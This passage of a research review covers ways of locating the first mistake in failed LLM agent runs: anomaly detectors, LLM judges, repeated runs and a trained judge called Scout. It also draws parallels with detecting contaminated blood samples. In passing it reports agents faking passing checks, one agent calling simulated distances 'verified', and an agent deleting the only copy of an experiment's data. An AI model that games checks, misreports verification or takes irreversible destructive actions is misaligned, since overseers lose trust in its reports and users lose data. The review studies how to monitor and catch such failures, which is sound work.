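Many tasks have no earlier version, but successful runs of similar tasks may be available for comparison. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (Yeh, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method called OAT, which learns what successful runs look like and then searches a failed run for the steps that don't fit.

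OAT starts from hidden states, the internal numbers from which a language model produces its next word. It averages them over each step and compresses the average into a list of 64 numbers, h. A small neural network learns from successful runs how these lists change from one step to the next. Given a failed run, the network reconstructs what each step should have looked like, ĥ, and the step's anomaly score is the squared distance between the two:

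e = ‖h − ĥ‖²

OAT flags a step if its score is higher than 80% of the scores in successful runs that the researchers had kept aside.

Yeh and colleagues collected 103 successful and 88 failed runs on MCP-Atlas, a benchmark for agents that use tools, and marked by hand the steps that contributed to each failure. The table shows how well several methods found those steps. Isolation forest is an older technique that scores each step separately and ignores their order.

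| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OAT | 0.443 | 0.484 | 0.435 |
| Isolation forest | 0.314 | 0.691 | 0.411 |
| One step chosen at random | 0.284 | 0.246 | 0.255 |
| GPT-5, asked to read the run | 0.217 | 0.183 | 0.181 |

OAT beat GPT-5, but so did choosing a step at random, which makes OAT's lead less impressive. Isolation forest came close to OAT, so most of the benefit seems to come from having successful runs to compare with, rather than from modelling the order of the steps. OAT was much faster than GPT-5, taking about a second per run, including the time for the hidden states, compared with about 40 seconds.

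The researchers also tested OAT, without retraining it, on the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, where the tasks, agents and underlying model were different. The three steps with the highest scores included the decisive error in 45.1% of runs, compared with 27.5% for GPT-5's answers.

*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* retested OAT with hidden states from a smaller model and required it to name the one decisive step. Accuracy ranged from 10.1% to 56.5% across five sets of failed runs. SOAP, a rival method in the same paper, takes its reference set from failed runs, on the grounds that most steps in a failed run are still ordinary. Its accuracy ranged from 23.2% to 61.8%. SOAP also treats earlier steps as more suspect when later ones look suspect, so the choice of reference set may not explain the whole difference.

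*Error Trace Regression* likewise scores each step by its distance from a reference set of healthy runs, then uses the score and the step's position to estimate whether the run will fail. On three benchmarks, it identified the root-cause step with a sensitivity of 0.81, compared with 0.47 for a method based on the probability the model assigned to each step and 0.23 for evaluating only the final outcome. Sensitivity doesn't measure how many other steps a method wrongly flags, so the 0.81 can't be compared with OAT's F1.

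OAT requires a run already known to have failed. Its cut-off is set to flag about a fifth of the steps in successful runs, or about six in a run of 30, so flags alone wouldn't show which runs had failed. OAT would probably also have trouble with the sales run, because successful runs load files too, and loading the wrong year's file looks much like loading the right one. In the examples that Yeh and colleagues examined, OAT gave high scores to invented facts and bugs in code. Where it missed the root cause, it still picked out steps where the agent had described the failure, but a silent failure may have no such step.

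### Drift after a tool or data source changes

A company may run hundreds of agents that depend on the same tools. Suppose a sales database starts to include delivery charges, which raises every total by 8%. With the limit of 11.4% worked out above, most of the monthly reports would still pass their delta checks, but about 28% would fail by rising too much, compared with 2.5% normally. Among 20 reports, that is five or six failures in the same direction instead of the expected none or one. A count like the one Yilmaz and colleagues use could detect this, although it would need its own alarm limits.

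The count should cover only runs that use the same source. If a quarter of the company's agents used the sales database and the company counted all its agents together, the share of upward failures would rise only to about 9%, which is easy to miss. Adjusting for the type of task would help for the same reason that adjusting for the department helps a laboratory. The company could measure success as laboratories do, by counting the runs affected before the alarm. The figures for blood tests don't indicate what that number would be, because agents' tasks vary far more than sodium tests do.

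A changed tool also makes a reference set of successful runs less reliable. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* points out that such a set can become outdated as agents and tasks change. Steps that are normal with the new tool may then look suspicious. If the company refreshes the set after a silent fault has begun, faulty runs can enter it as examples of success, and the fault may then look normal.

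As in the laboratory, this kind of monitoring wouldn't find the sales agent's mistake. One agent loading one wrong file changes one report.

### Repeated runs

When there is no earlier output or reference set, a reviewer can give the agent the same task several times and compare the answers. If one of five runs loads the older file, its chart will differ from the other four. A difference gives the reviewer a reason to check the runs, but it doesn't show which one is right, and some tasks have several acceptable answers.

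The main objection is that all the runs may make the same early mistake. Suppose an agent gets 20% of its tasks wrong. If the runs were independent, three runs would all be wrong on 0.2³, or 0.8%, of tasks. Now suppose instead that 10% of tasks contain something that misleads every run, such as an ambiguous request, and that on the other tasks each run goes wrong independently 11.1% of the time. The overall error rate is still 20%, but three runs would all be wrong on:

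0.1 + 0.9 × 0.111³ ≈ 10.1% of tasks

Ten runs would hardly improve on this, because extra runs remove only the independent errors.

The sales request could easily be a task of this kind. If the older file comes first in the folder and the model tends to take the first plausible file, every run will load it, so repeating the run won't reveal the mistake. It makes more sense to change whatever might be misleading the agent, for instance by listing the files in a different order, rewording the request or using a model from another developer.

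### Premature commitment

Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, looked for signs that an agent has settled on an approach before it finishes. They call this premature commitment when it prevents the agent from making a useful correction. Their agent, built on the 2024 model Llama-3.1-70B, searched for documents to answer 100 HotpotQA questions, ten times each. Many of the questions require facts from more than one document.

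At a given step s, the researchers took the hidden state h from each run and measured how alike the runs were. The measure is the average cosine similarity over all pairs of runs, where 1 means that two states point in exactly the same direction:

similarity at step s = average of cos(hᵢ, hⱼ) over all pairs of runs i and j

The more alike the states were at step 4, the less the completed runs varied in length (a correlation of −0.35). The same pattern appeared with two other models and on a second set of questions. Mehta and Datta then built a monitor that used the states from only three unfinished runs. It predicted whether the finished runs would vary a lot or a little, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.81. That figure appears to come from the easier version of their test, which left out the middle 60% of questions.

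Much of the hidden states' predictive signal came from the text the agents had retrieved. Runs that retrieved similar text had similar hidden states and behaved similarly. Similarity of the retrieved text predicted variation in behaviour better than the hidden states did, with a correlation of −0.63, and once the researchers accounted for it, the hidden states added almost nothing. A team that can't see inside its model could therefore compare the retrieved documents instead and lose little predictive accuracy. On the harder half of the questions, the hidden states were unrelated to the variation in behaviour.

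The monitor shows that the runs have settled on an answer, but not whether that answer is right. Mehta and Datta compared 62 questions that the agent usually got right with 21 that it usually got wrong while giving much the same answer each time. The average similarity between runs was 0.903 for the first group and 0.932 for the second, a difference that could be due to chance.

This comparison may be less clear than it looks, because the marking was probably too strict. The agent scored ten out of ten on 64 questions and zero on 23, so its accuracy was at most 76%. In a later experiment with the same model, again on 100 HotpotQA questions, the researchers also accepted answers that shared enough words with the reference answer, and accuracy was 92.3%. Some of the confidently wrong answers may therefore have been correct but worded differently. Even so, the measure compares the runs only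 with each other, so it can't detect a mistake they share.

The researchers also didn't observe an agent rejecting evidence that would have corrected it, so they can't say whether any of the settling was premature. To test the effect of pushing an agent to settle, they told it after step 3 to commit to a reasoning strategy before continuing. This reduced the variation in run length by 28% compared with neutral text of the same length, but accuracy was nearly the same (90.8% with the instruction and 90.2% with the neutral text).

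## What later events reveal about an earlier step

Some evidence against a result arrives only after someone has accepted it. The woman in Zoubi's report had a haemoglobin of 5 grams per decilitre (g/dL) on arrival and 14.1 the next morning, after two units of blood. One unit usually raises an adult's haemoglobin by about 1 g/dL, so the transfusion could explain a rise to 7 but not to 14. The second result showed that the first was false, but she had already had the transfusion and the endoscopy.

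### Blood counts that fall and recover

Maucione, McLamb and colleagues (2026), in *Identification of IV fluid contamination in complete blood counts*, searched hospital records for this pattern. Intravenous fluid contains no blood cells, so it lowers every concentration in the blood count by the same proportion, and all the values rise again in the next properly drawn specimen. The table compares two invented patients. The first patient's middle specimen is 20% intravenous fluid. The second patient bled and received fluids, then received two units of red cells before the last specimen.

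| | Before | Current | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Diluted specimen** | | | |
| Haemoglobin (g/dL) | 8.4 | 6.7 | 8.3 |
| Platelets (billion per litre) | 210 | 168 | 206 |
| White cells (billion per litre) | 9.0 | 7.2 | 9.1 |
| **Real bleeding, then transfusion** | | | |
| Haemoglobin (g/dL) | 8.4 | 6.7 | 8.7 |
| Platelets (billion per litre) | 210 | 168 | 165 |
| White cells (billion per litre) | 9.0 | 7.2 | 7.0 |

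A delta check can't distinguish these patients, because their first two counts are identical. The third count can, since transfused red cells raise haemoglobin but not platelets or white cells. Recovery of all three values doesn't prove that the specimen was bad, however. If the patient had received a lot of fluid, the low result was correct, because the fluid diluted the blood in the body and the counts recovered as it left.

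Maucione and colleagues used sets of three blood counts, with the earlier and later counts each within 48 hours of the current one. The data came from the University of Utah and Washington University in St Louis, and each institution had its own model. The models used haemoglobin, platelets and white cells from the current count, the change in each from the previous count and to the next one, and combinations of these values that reflect how they vary together.

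No reliable record shows which past specimens contained fluid, so the researchers simulated the errors. They took 278,447 sets from Utah and 945,736 from Washington University, all from 2021 to 2023, and mathematically diluted the current count in a random half. They labelled the other half clean, although some of those specimens must have contained fluid. Diluting real specimens in the laboratory confirmed the arithmetic.

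To test on real errors, the researchers used 1,000 randomly chosen sets from each institution that experts had labelled by reading patients' charts. The area under the ROC curve was 0.972 for Utah and 0.957 for Washington University. They set the cut-off so that about four in five flags were correct, and at that cut-off more than half of the contaminated counts were missed. They also tested 1,000 sets from each institution in which the patient had received red cells between the current and later counts. In these sets, only slightly more than half of the flags were correct, perhaps because a transfusion can make a real fall in haemoglobin look like a false one.

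### A year of counts and transfusions

The researchers then ran the models on all the suitable counts from 2024:

| | Utah | Washington University |
|---|---|---|
| Blood counts | 288,204 | 691,118 |
| Counts with one before and one after | 110,299 (38%) | about 322,000 (46%) |
| Of these, flagged as contaminated | 2,208 (2.0%) | 7,559 (2.3%) |
| Transfusions the method could assess | 7,632 | 27,980 |
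| Of these, flagged as potentially unnecessary | 686 (9%) | 1,690 (6%) |

The laboratories had reported all 9,767 flagged counts without comment. When false flags and missed errors are taken into account, the true share of contaminated counts may be 4% or more. The group's earlier chart review also found about 4%, but the expert labels came from that review, so it doesn't independently confirm the estimate.

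Fluid typically made up an estimated 13% to 14% of a flagged specimen, enough to make a haemoglobin of 8.1 read as 7.0, the most common transfusion threshold. The researchers called a transfusion potentially unnecessary if the model had flagged the blood count before it, and if haemoglobin afterwards was above 8 and higher than in both earlier counts. Chart reviewers agreed in 158 of 165 such cases (96%).

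That agreement may be too favourable, because the researchers had developed the rule on the same cases. A transfusion also raises haemoglobin, which helps to satisfy the rule's last two conditions even when the patient needed the blood. The percentages in the table leave out transfusions that the method couldn't assess. The flagged transfusions make up about 5% of all recorded transfusions at Utah and 4% at Washington University, but that is still 2,376 transfusions in a year. At the usual rate of one or two reactions per thousand, between two and five of them would have caused a reaction, ranging from symptomless to life-threatening.

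A second tube provided some of the best evidence that the flags were right. Staff often fill a tube for a chemistry panel just before the one for the blood count, so fluid in the line should affect both. At Washington University, the researchers found 4,143 flagged counts with at least 10% fluid and a chemistry panel from the same draw. A separate model found contamination in 3,410 of those panels (82%). The same group's chemistry system had flagged only 2.5% of routine panels over a year. The chemistry tubes also tended to contain slightly more fluid than the blood count tubes, as expected for the tube filled first. But genuinely diluted blood would also affect both tubes, so some of the agreement may come from patients with that condition.

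The method needs the later specimen, so it can audit past results but can't stop a doctor from acting on a false one. The change in haemoglobin to the next count influenced the models more than any other single measurement, including the change from the previous count. Maucione and colleagues note that a live version would have to work without the later count. A hospital can use the current version to find out where contamination is common and check whether better training reduces it.

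The method also depends on someone ordering another count. The next count came sooner after flagged results than after others, possibly because some doctors doubted those results. If nobody doubts a false result and the patient goes home, there may be no later count to correct it.

### Feedback from an agent's environment

An agent gets new evidence after every action, such as an error message, a test result or a changed screen. Rahman and colleagues found that this feedback matters more than whether the agent notices its own mistakes. In software runs, the agents' written reasoning did not acknowledge the first mistake 76% of the time, yet the agents still solved 72% of the tasks. Computer-use agents usually noticed their first mistake but solved only 19% of their tasks.

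A failing test can lead to a repair even if the agent never works out what it did wrong. Suppose an agent misdiagnoses a bug and edits the wrong function. The test still fails, so the agent tries another function, and eventually the test passes. Terminal output also shows failed commands, but it usually isn't enough to confirm that the whole task was done correctly.

The two kinds of task also differ in difficulty, which could explain some of the gap. The first row of this table is an estimate from the counts that Rahman and colleagues published:

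| Share of runs solved | Software | Computer use |
|---|---|---|
| No marked mistake | about 76% | about 51% |
| Any first mistake | 72% | 19% |
| First mistake noticed by the agent | 76% | 18% |
| First mistake not noticed | 76% | 16% |

Computer-use agents did worse than software agents even in runs without a marked mistake, so their tasks were probably harder. But compared with those runs, runs with a first mistake had a success rate about 32 percentage points lower in computer use and about 4 points lower in software. This fits the researchers' explanation, though mistakes may also be more common on the hardest tasks. Within each kind of task, noticing the mistake made almost no difference. The last two rows probably leave out software runs without readable reasoning, which would explain why both figures are above 72%. Rahman and colleagues describe their findings on recovery as directional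 because the samples were small.

The agents in these runs rarely caught a first mistake when nothing visibly broke. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) tested the effect of visibility more directly. Six models, including versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek, worked on 24 tasks with simulated tools. In most of the 1,920 trials, the test program introduced one fault. Some faults produced an explicit error, such as a timeout, while others returned a believable wrong value, such as a number changed by 20% to 60%.

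The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error and 58.8% of trials with a silent one. They also did so in 26.8% of trials with no inserted fault, partly because the simulated tools sometimes produced real errors. Instructing the agents to check each result didn't improve detection. Models that reason before answering noticed fewer faults than their non-reasoning counterparts but changed their plans more often, and recovered about equally well.

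Agents correct many small errors themselves. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,259 runs on websites and desktop applications and found 1,403 errors. The agents corrected 725 of these (52%), often within a few steps. In one run, an agent looking for a flight clicked the browser's address bar instead of the departure field and typed "SEA" there. It recognized the problem one step later and reopened the airline's site three steps after that.

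This seems more encouraging than the 19% success rate for computer use, but the two studies counted different things. Duan and colleagues counted an error as corrected if the agent removed that obstacle, even if the task later failed. Many of the errors in their study were also easy to see on the screen, such as "SEA" in the wrong box, whereas last year's sales figures look normal in a chart.

### Evidence that agents leave unused

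An agent can receive useful evidence without changing what it does. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, studied 95 failed runs by teams of agents, mostly from the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues. In 68 of them (72%), something in the log contradicted the error before the run ended. This evidence was present when the error began in 32 runs and arrived later in the other 36.

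Agents acted on the evidence in only 7 of the 68 runs. In 41 runs, the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged it and carried on. For example, an agent checking distances to gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

Wang and colleagues found that agents responded to a problem in 34 of the 95 runs, usually by retrying or making a new plan. None of these responses removed the whole error, and only four removed part of it. Typically the agent changed its next action but kept the false belief that had caused the problem, which then came back in another form.

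These figures probably overstate how often agents ignore evidence, because the study included only failed runs and so left out any run where an agent used a contradiction to correct itself and then succeeded. Claude did all the annotation, and no human checked its judgements about what counted as contradictory evidence. A contradiction is also easier to see for a reader who knows that the run failed.

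### How Wu's silent failures came to light

In the personal-assistant system that Wu studied, a person reading the output discovered about 70% of the silent failures. For example, the owner noticed that a digest looked shallow or that the previous day's analysis hadn't arrived. The system's 4,286 unit tests and 827 other automated checks kept passing during most of the incidents. This comparison makes the tests look somewhat worse than they are, because the study included only silent failures and so left out any that the tests caught immediately.

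The shortest delay was 13 hours. The agent had saved notes in HEARTBEAT.md without recognizing that the system used this file for control. Because the file was no longer empty, the system began instructing the model to reply with a fixed code if nothing needed attention. Another program removed that code from outgoing messages. The owner received no replies until the problem was discovered.

The longest delay was 60 days. Backups to an external disk were failing because macOS didn't allow scheduled jobs to access it. The same restriction blocked some of the diagnostic tools, which returned nothing, and the system recorded the empty output as normal. The operators ruled out six other explanations before they found the refusals in the operating system's log. Wu concludes that the delay depends on how far a fault is from anyone or anything that observes it. Someone waiting for a reply soon notices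 that it's missing, but few people look at a backup until they need it.

Wu also reviewed the first 15 incidents to see whether automated checks could have prevented them. The checks that existed beforehand would have fully caught none of the incidents and given partial warning of two. In 12 of the 15, nobody had thought to check for that kind of fault. The checks added after the incidents could block a repeat of 13 of them (87%).

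The owner now sets aside 30 minutes a week to read the output. A language model also reviews the previous day's messages, and it has found real faults, including an invented claim and two bugs in the reviewer. The 70% figure may not apply to systems with less attentive owners.

### An outage traced to an old wiki page

*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the company's retail website had four high-severity incidents in one week, including a six-hour outage. In one recent incident, according to Amazon, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon calls the cause a user error "unrelated to AI" and says that its systems let the error spread further than it should have.

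Amazon has an interest in playing down its AI tools' role. The Financial Times reported that an internal document had at first named AI-assisted changes as a factor in a series of incidents, which Amazon disputes. Even in Amazon's account, the early error was in the information the tool used, and a person then acted on the tool's advice. Amazon doesn't explain whether the tool could have detected that the page was out of date, so it's unclear whether the tool itself made a mistake.

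### What makes a later event informative

A later event is evidence about an early step only if it is more likely after an error than after a correct step, or less likely. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

odds of an error after the event = odds before × (probability of the event if there was an error ÷ probability if there was none)

Suppose the agent loads the wrong year's file in 10% of sales runs. The chart program finishes without an error message whichever file the agent loads, so the ratio is 1 and the chance of a mistake stays at 10%. Suppose also that the finance department's accounts differ from the agent's total by more than 5% in 90% of runs with the wrong file and 3% of runs with the right one. The ratio is then 30, so a difference of more than 5% raises the chance of a mistake from 10% to about 77%.

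Kraishan's results suggest that an agent's own reports of problems are weaker evidence. The agents reported a problem in 58.8% of trials with a silent fault and 26.8% of trials without one, a ratio of about 2.2. If one run in ten had a silent fault, such a report would raise the chance of a fault from 10% to only about 20%.

The evidence should also come from a source other than the agent. An agent that misunderstands a task can write a test with the same misunderstanding, and the test will pass. This can happen to human programmers too. In Wu's system, a program looked for a file in three wrong places, and its tests passed because they had put the file where the program expected it. The fault lasted five days. Rahman and colleagues found agents that faked a passing check, most often on open-ended tasks with no automatic check to expose them.

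Finally, the evidence has to arrive while someone can still prevent the harm. Of the 65 unsafe actions in Rahman and colleagues' safety audit, 75% were irreversible. In one run, an agent that had run out of disk space deleted the only copy of the data from a long experiment, which no later test could have recovered.

The sales run could produce several kinds of later evidence:

| Later event | Depends on which file the agent loaded? | Independent of the agent? | In time? |
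|---|---|---|---|
| The chart program finishes normally | No | Yes | Yes |
| The agent rereads its summary and approves it | Hardly | No | Yes |
| The finance department's total is different | Yes | Yes | Only if the manager sees it before using the chart |
| The shop runs out of stock in August | Yes | Yes | No |

In the last row, the manager has ordered too little stock because the chart showed a dip in August. This is the clearest evidence in the table, but it comes too late. The company could prevent the loss by requiring someone to compare the finance department's total with the agent's before ordering stock. Similarly, if a patient is stable and the low haemoglobin is unexpected, a doctor can order a second count before the transfusion instead of after.

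## Finding the first mistake by reading the whole log

When later evidence shows that a run failed, someone still has to find the step where it went wrong. A log can have hundreds of steps, so researchers often give this job to a language model acting as a judge. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues introduced the Who&When benchmark and used it to compare three ways for a judge to search a log.

The simplest method is to show the judge the whole log at once and ask it to name the step with the decisive error. Alternatively, the judge can read the log step by step, decide after each step whether the decisive error has just happened, and stop at the first yes. In repeated halving, the judge picks which half of the log contains the error, then does the same with that half, and so on until one step remains. For the 20-step sales run, the first method would take one question, the second up to 20, and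 the third about five.

Each search can fail in a different way. A judge that reads the whole log has all the context but must pick one step out of many. In a step-by-step search, a single false alarm ends the search too early. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 5% of sound steps, and the first mistake is at step 14, the median for failed software runs in the study by Rahman and colleagues. The judge then has a 51% chance (0.95¹³) of reaching the mistake without a false alarm. With halving, one wrong answer permanently sends the search into the wrong half. If each of five answers is right 85% of the time, all five are right 44% of the time. The first answer may also be the hardest. In the sales run, neither half looks wrong unless the judge compares the file name at step 3 with the manager's request.

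### Who&When in 2025 and now

Who&When contains 184 failed runs in which teams of agents built on GPT-4o tried to answer questions that needed web searches, files or code. A program assembled the teams for 126 of these runs, which average about 9 steps. The other 58 runs come from a team that people designed, and they average about 52 steps.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that the best method in 2025 identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of runs but the decisive step in only 14.2%, and that some methods did worse than random guessing. For comparison, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *RecordRoute* that always naming the first step would be right in 15.9% of the short runs.

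The researchers who developed SOAP later repeated the three searches on half of the runs, using GPT-4o and a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B. The table shows how often each search found the exact step, according to *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*

| Search | GPT-4o, short runs | GPT-4o, long runs | Qwen3.5-9B, short runs | Qwen3.5-9B, long runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log | 14.8% | 6.9% | 17.5% | 11.5% |
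| Step by step | 20.6% | 13.8% | 10.6% | 16.1% |
| Halving | 22.2% | 4.6% | 2.7% | 13.8% |

No search method was best in every case. On short runs, halving gave GPT-4o its best score but gave Qwen its worst, far below the roughly 11% expected from random guessing. Giving Qwen the right answer to the original question raised its whole-log score on short runs only from 17.5% to 21.2%, so the missing answer explains only a small part of its low score.

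Newer models do much better. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, tested five:

| Judge | Exact step, short runs | Exact step, long runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.4% | 35.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.8% | 25.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 50.8% | 35.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.0% | 39.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42.9% | 28.6% |

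The percentages match test sets of 63 short runs and 28 long ones, so the best and worst judges on long runs differ by only four runs. Newer models have since overtaken all five and may score higher. But Who&When has been public since 2025, and its answers may be in recent models' training data, which would inflate their scores.

### Six judges on longer runs

Rahman and colleagues tested judges with the whole-log search on Traverse, the benchmark they built from their annotated runs. The judge received the task, the log and the definition of an error, and returned the number of the first wrong step, or −1 if it found none. The table covers the 306 software runs, 541 computer-use runs and 38 science runs with a marked mistake. "Within 3" means the judge's answer was at most three steps from the right one.

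| Judge | Software, exact | Software, within 3 | Computer use, exact | Computer use, within 3 | Science, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.8% | 45.8% | 29.9% | 53.2% | 57.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.9% | 48.7% | 32.3% | 53.5% | 63.2% |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 19.1% | 32.4% | 22.7% | 39.9% | 52.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 17.9% | 31.5% | 27.7% | 46.8% | 36.8% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 12.1% | 30.7% | 32.2% | 54.2% | 50.0% |
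| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.2% | 17.3% | 24.6% | 41.9% | 39.5% |

These scores depend on both noticing that a failed run contains a mistake and identifying the step where it occurred. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged only 31.7% of the failed software runs, which explains most of its low score. In the runs it flagged, it named the exact step about 23% of the time, not far below GPT-5.5's 27%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 38%. In computer use, every judge flagged at least 84% of the failed runs, so their low scores there come mainly from naming the wrong step.

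Judges did best on the science runs, which were the shortest, with a median of under 10 steps. GPT-5.5's 63.2% is 24 of 38 runs. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to run length, and report that within each kind of task the judges' answers were furthest from the right step in the longest runs. But random guesses would also be further off in longer runs, so this doesn't by itself show that judges reason worse about them.

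### Weak judges or unclear labels?

The low scores could mean that the judges are weak or that the labels are debatable. If an agent makes a false assumption at one step and acts on it at the next, two careful readers may disagree about which step was the first mistake.

The annotators' agreement gives a rough idea of how well a person would score. Across all the runs in the study, about 45% have a marked first mistake. Cohen's kappa was 0.77 for whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 for which step it was. If both annotators marked mistakes at the same rate, and the second kappa counts "no mistake" as one possible answer, 1,000 runs would divide roughly like this:

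| Result | Runs |
|---|---|
| Both annotators find no mistake | 497 |
| Only one finds a mistake | 114 |
| Both find a mistake, at the same step | 319 |
| Both find a mistake, at different steps | 70 |

Each annotator would mark a mistake in 446 of these runs (319 + 70 + half of 114), and the two would name the same step in 319, or about 72%. The best judges scored 26.8% in software and 32.3% in computer use. Unclear labels may therefore explain some of the judges' misses, but probably not most. The estimate pools all three kinds of task, and people may agree less on the hardest runs. But a third annotator settled the disagreements, so the final labels should be more reliable than one person's.

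The tolerance results are harder to interpret. Accepting answers within three steps of the official label raised GPT-5.5's score in software from 21.9% to 48.7%. Some of the added answers may be reasonable alternatives to the label, but others are within range only by luck. The accepted range covers up to seven steps. In a run of 23 steps, the median for failed software runs, a random guess would land in that range about 28% of the time and be exactly right only 4% of the time.

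GPT-5.5 does well above chance on both measures. But in 51% of the failed software runs, it either found no mistake or named a step more than three steps from the labelled one, which is too far to be explained by disagreement over which of two neighbouring steps contained the first mistake.

How much a near miss matters depends on how the answer is used. A programmer who reads seven steps instead of 30 has still saved time. A system that automatically rewinds a run to the named step needs a more exact answer, because the mistake stays in the run if the judge names a later step.

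### Scout, a small trained judge

Rahman and colleagues also tested whether a small model could learn to locate mistakes. They started with Qwen3-4B-Thinking, an open model with 4 billion parameters, about a hundredth the size of the largest Qwen judge in the table. They trained it on 1,904 software and computer-use runs and called the result Scout. Scout reads a run, reasons about each step and marks each one correct or incorrect.

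The human labels contained verdicts but no reasons, so the researchers gave Gemini 3 Flash the correct labels and had it write the reasons. They kept an explanation only if its verdicts matched every label. The verdicts are therefore reliable, but the reasoning may not be, because a model given the answer can make up a justification for it.

Scout first learned to imitate these explanations, which is supervised fine-tuning. The second stage was reinforcement learning. Scout wrote four analyses of each run, a program scored them against the human labels, and training made the analyses that scored above the group's average more likely. The score was:

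reward = 0.7 × step score + 0.3 × verdict

The verdict is 1 if Scout is right about whether the run contains a mistake, and 0 otherwise. In a run without mistakes, the step score is 1 if Scout marks every step correct, and 0 otherwise. In a run with mistakes:

step score = Rc × Ri

Rc is the share of correct steps that Scout marks correct, and Ri is the share of incorrect steps that it marks incorrect. The table uses an invented run of 30 steps, three of them wrong, to show why the researchers multiplied these two recalls instead of averaging them.

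| Scout's labels | Rc | Ri | Average | Product | Full reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every step correct | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Every step incorrect | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.30 |
| One wrong step found, no false alarms | 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| Two wrong steps found, three false alarms | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.71 |

If Scout marked every step as correct, it would get 0.5 with the average, even though it had found no mistakes, and 0 with the product. This behavior is hard to train away because about nine in ten steps in the training runs are correct.

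The product also has the drawback of being 0 for every analysis that misses all the wrong steps. If all four analyses of a run score 0, Scout learns nothing from comparing them. The verdict term helps by giving 0.3 to an analysis that at least correctly indicates that something went wrong.

The reward gives the first mistake no special weight. Failed computer-use runs in the training data contain between seven and eight wrong steps on average. If Scout missed the first of eight wrong steps and found the other seven without a false alarm, it would earn 0.91 but still name the wrong step as the first mistake.

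The researchers set aside 258 runs, 133 of which had failed, to compare Scout with the larger judges. They report that Scout located mistakes better, and that the skill carried over to science runs, which it had never seen in training. They give no scores for either finding in the text, so it's hard to tell how large the improvement is.

They do give figures for a different use of Scout, choosing among several attempts at the same task. Scout estimates the probability that each attempt is correct, and the system keeps the one with the highest estimate.

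| Benchmark | One attempt | Chosen by Gemini 3.1 Pro | Chosen by Gemini 3.0 Flash | Chosen by Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (computer use) | 81.8% | 84.3% | 80.9% | 90.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 75.6% | 75.8% | 77.4% | 78.0% |

Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks, so Scout's lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro is about five tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, its lead over Gemini 3.0 Flash is three tasks out of 500. The 75.6% in the table is Claude Opus 4.6's score, but Gemini 3.5 Flash alone solved 76.8%, which reduces the gain from choosing to 1.2 percentage points. In science, Scout raised success from 50.1% to 53.2%.

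The researchers attribute the larger gain on Terminal-Bench to Scout's training runs, most of which were terminal tasks. If some of those runs attempted the same tasks as the test, familiarity may also have helped. The gains are only indirect evidence that Scout can locate errors, because choosing a good attempt doesn't require finding the mistake in a bad one.

### Learning without step labels

Labelling every step by hand is slow. OAT, by Yeh and colleagues, avoids this by using successful runs as its reference set, and SOAP avoids it by using failed runs.

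Like OAT, SOAP represents each step by an average of a language model's hidden states. It then uses singular value decomposition to find the main directions in the reference set, in order of importance. The first directions may mostly capture shared features such as the format of the log, and the last ones may be noise, so SOAP uses only a band of the directions. Ordinary steps tend to lie strongly along the directions in this band, so a step that doesn't gets a high suspicion score.

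The most suspicious step may only be a consequence of the error, such as a failed retry. SOAP therefore passes some of the suspicion back to earlier steps:

new score = own score + γ × weighted average of the later steps' scores

The weights come from the model's attention, which indicates how much each later step draws on the earlier one. Suppose an agent loads the wrong file (score 0.6), cleans it (0.3) and then gets a visible error (0.9). Step 2 can draw only on step 1, so that weight is 1. Suppose step 3 draws 70% on step 1 and 30% on step 2, and γ is 0.6. Step 1 then scores:

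0.6 + 0.6 × (1 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.9) ÷ (1 + 0.7) ≈ 0.93

Step 2 scores 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.84. Step 3 has no later steps, so its score stays at 0.9. This makes step 1 the most likely location of the first mistake.

Using Qwen3.5-9B, SOAP found the decisive step in 47.6% of the short Who&When runs and 34.5% of the long ones, compared with 16.7% and 10.1% for OAT. These scores are close to those of the much larger models that Zheng and colleagues tested, though the test runs weren't identical. With only twelve reference runs, SOAP still found the decisive step in 43.4% of the short runs.

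Passing suspicion back raised the score from 39.2% to 47.6% on short runs but only from 33.3% to 34.5% on long runs, even though an early error in a long run has more later steps to affect. SOAP also relies on some step labels, because the researchers used them on a fifth of the runs to choose settings such as γ and the band of directions.

Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, take their signal from the way developers train language models. Reinforcement learning typically rewards a model for success while holding it close to an earlier version, the reference model. If a penalty of strength β does this, the best possible trained model π* is related to the reference model π_ref by:

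π*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) × exp(A(s,a) ÷ β)

Here a is the next word or part of a word, s is everything before it, and A is the advantage, a measure of how much better a is than the model's usual choice in that situation. Rearranging gives what Oh and colleagues call the progress advantage:

A(s,a) = β × log(π*(a|s) ÷ π_ref(a|s))

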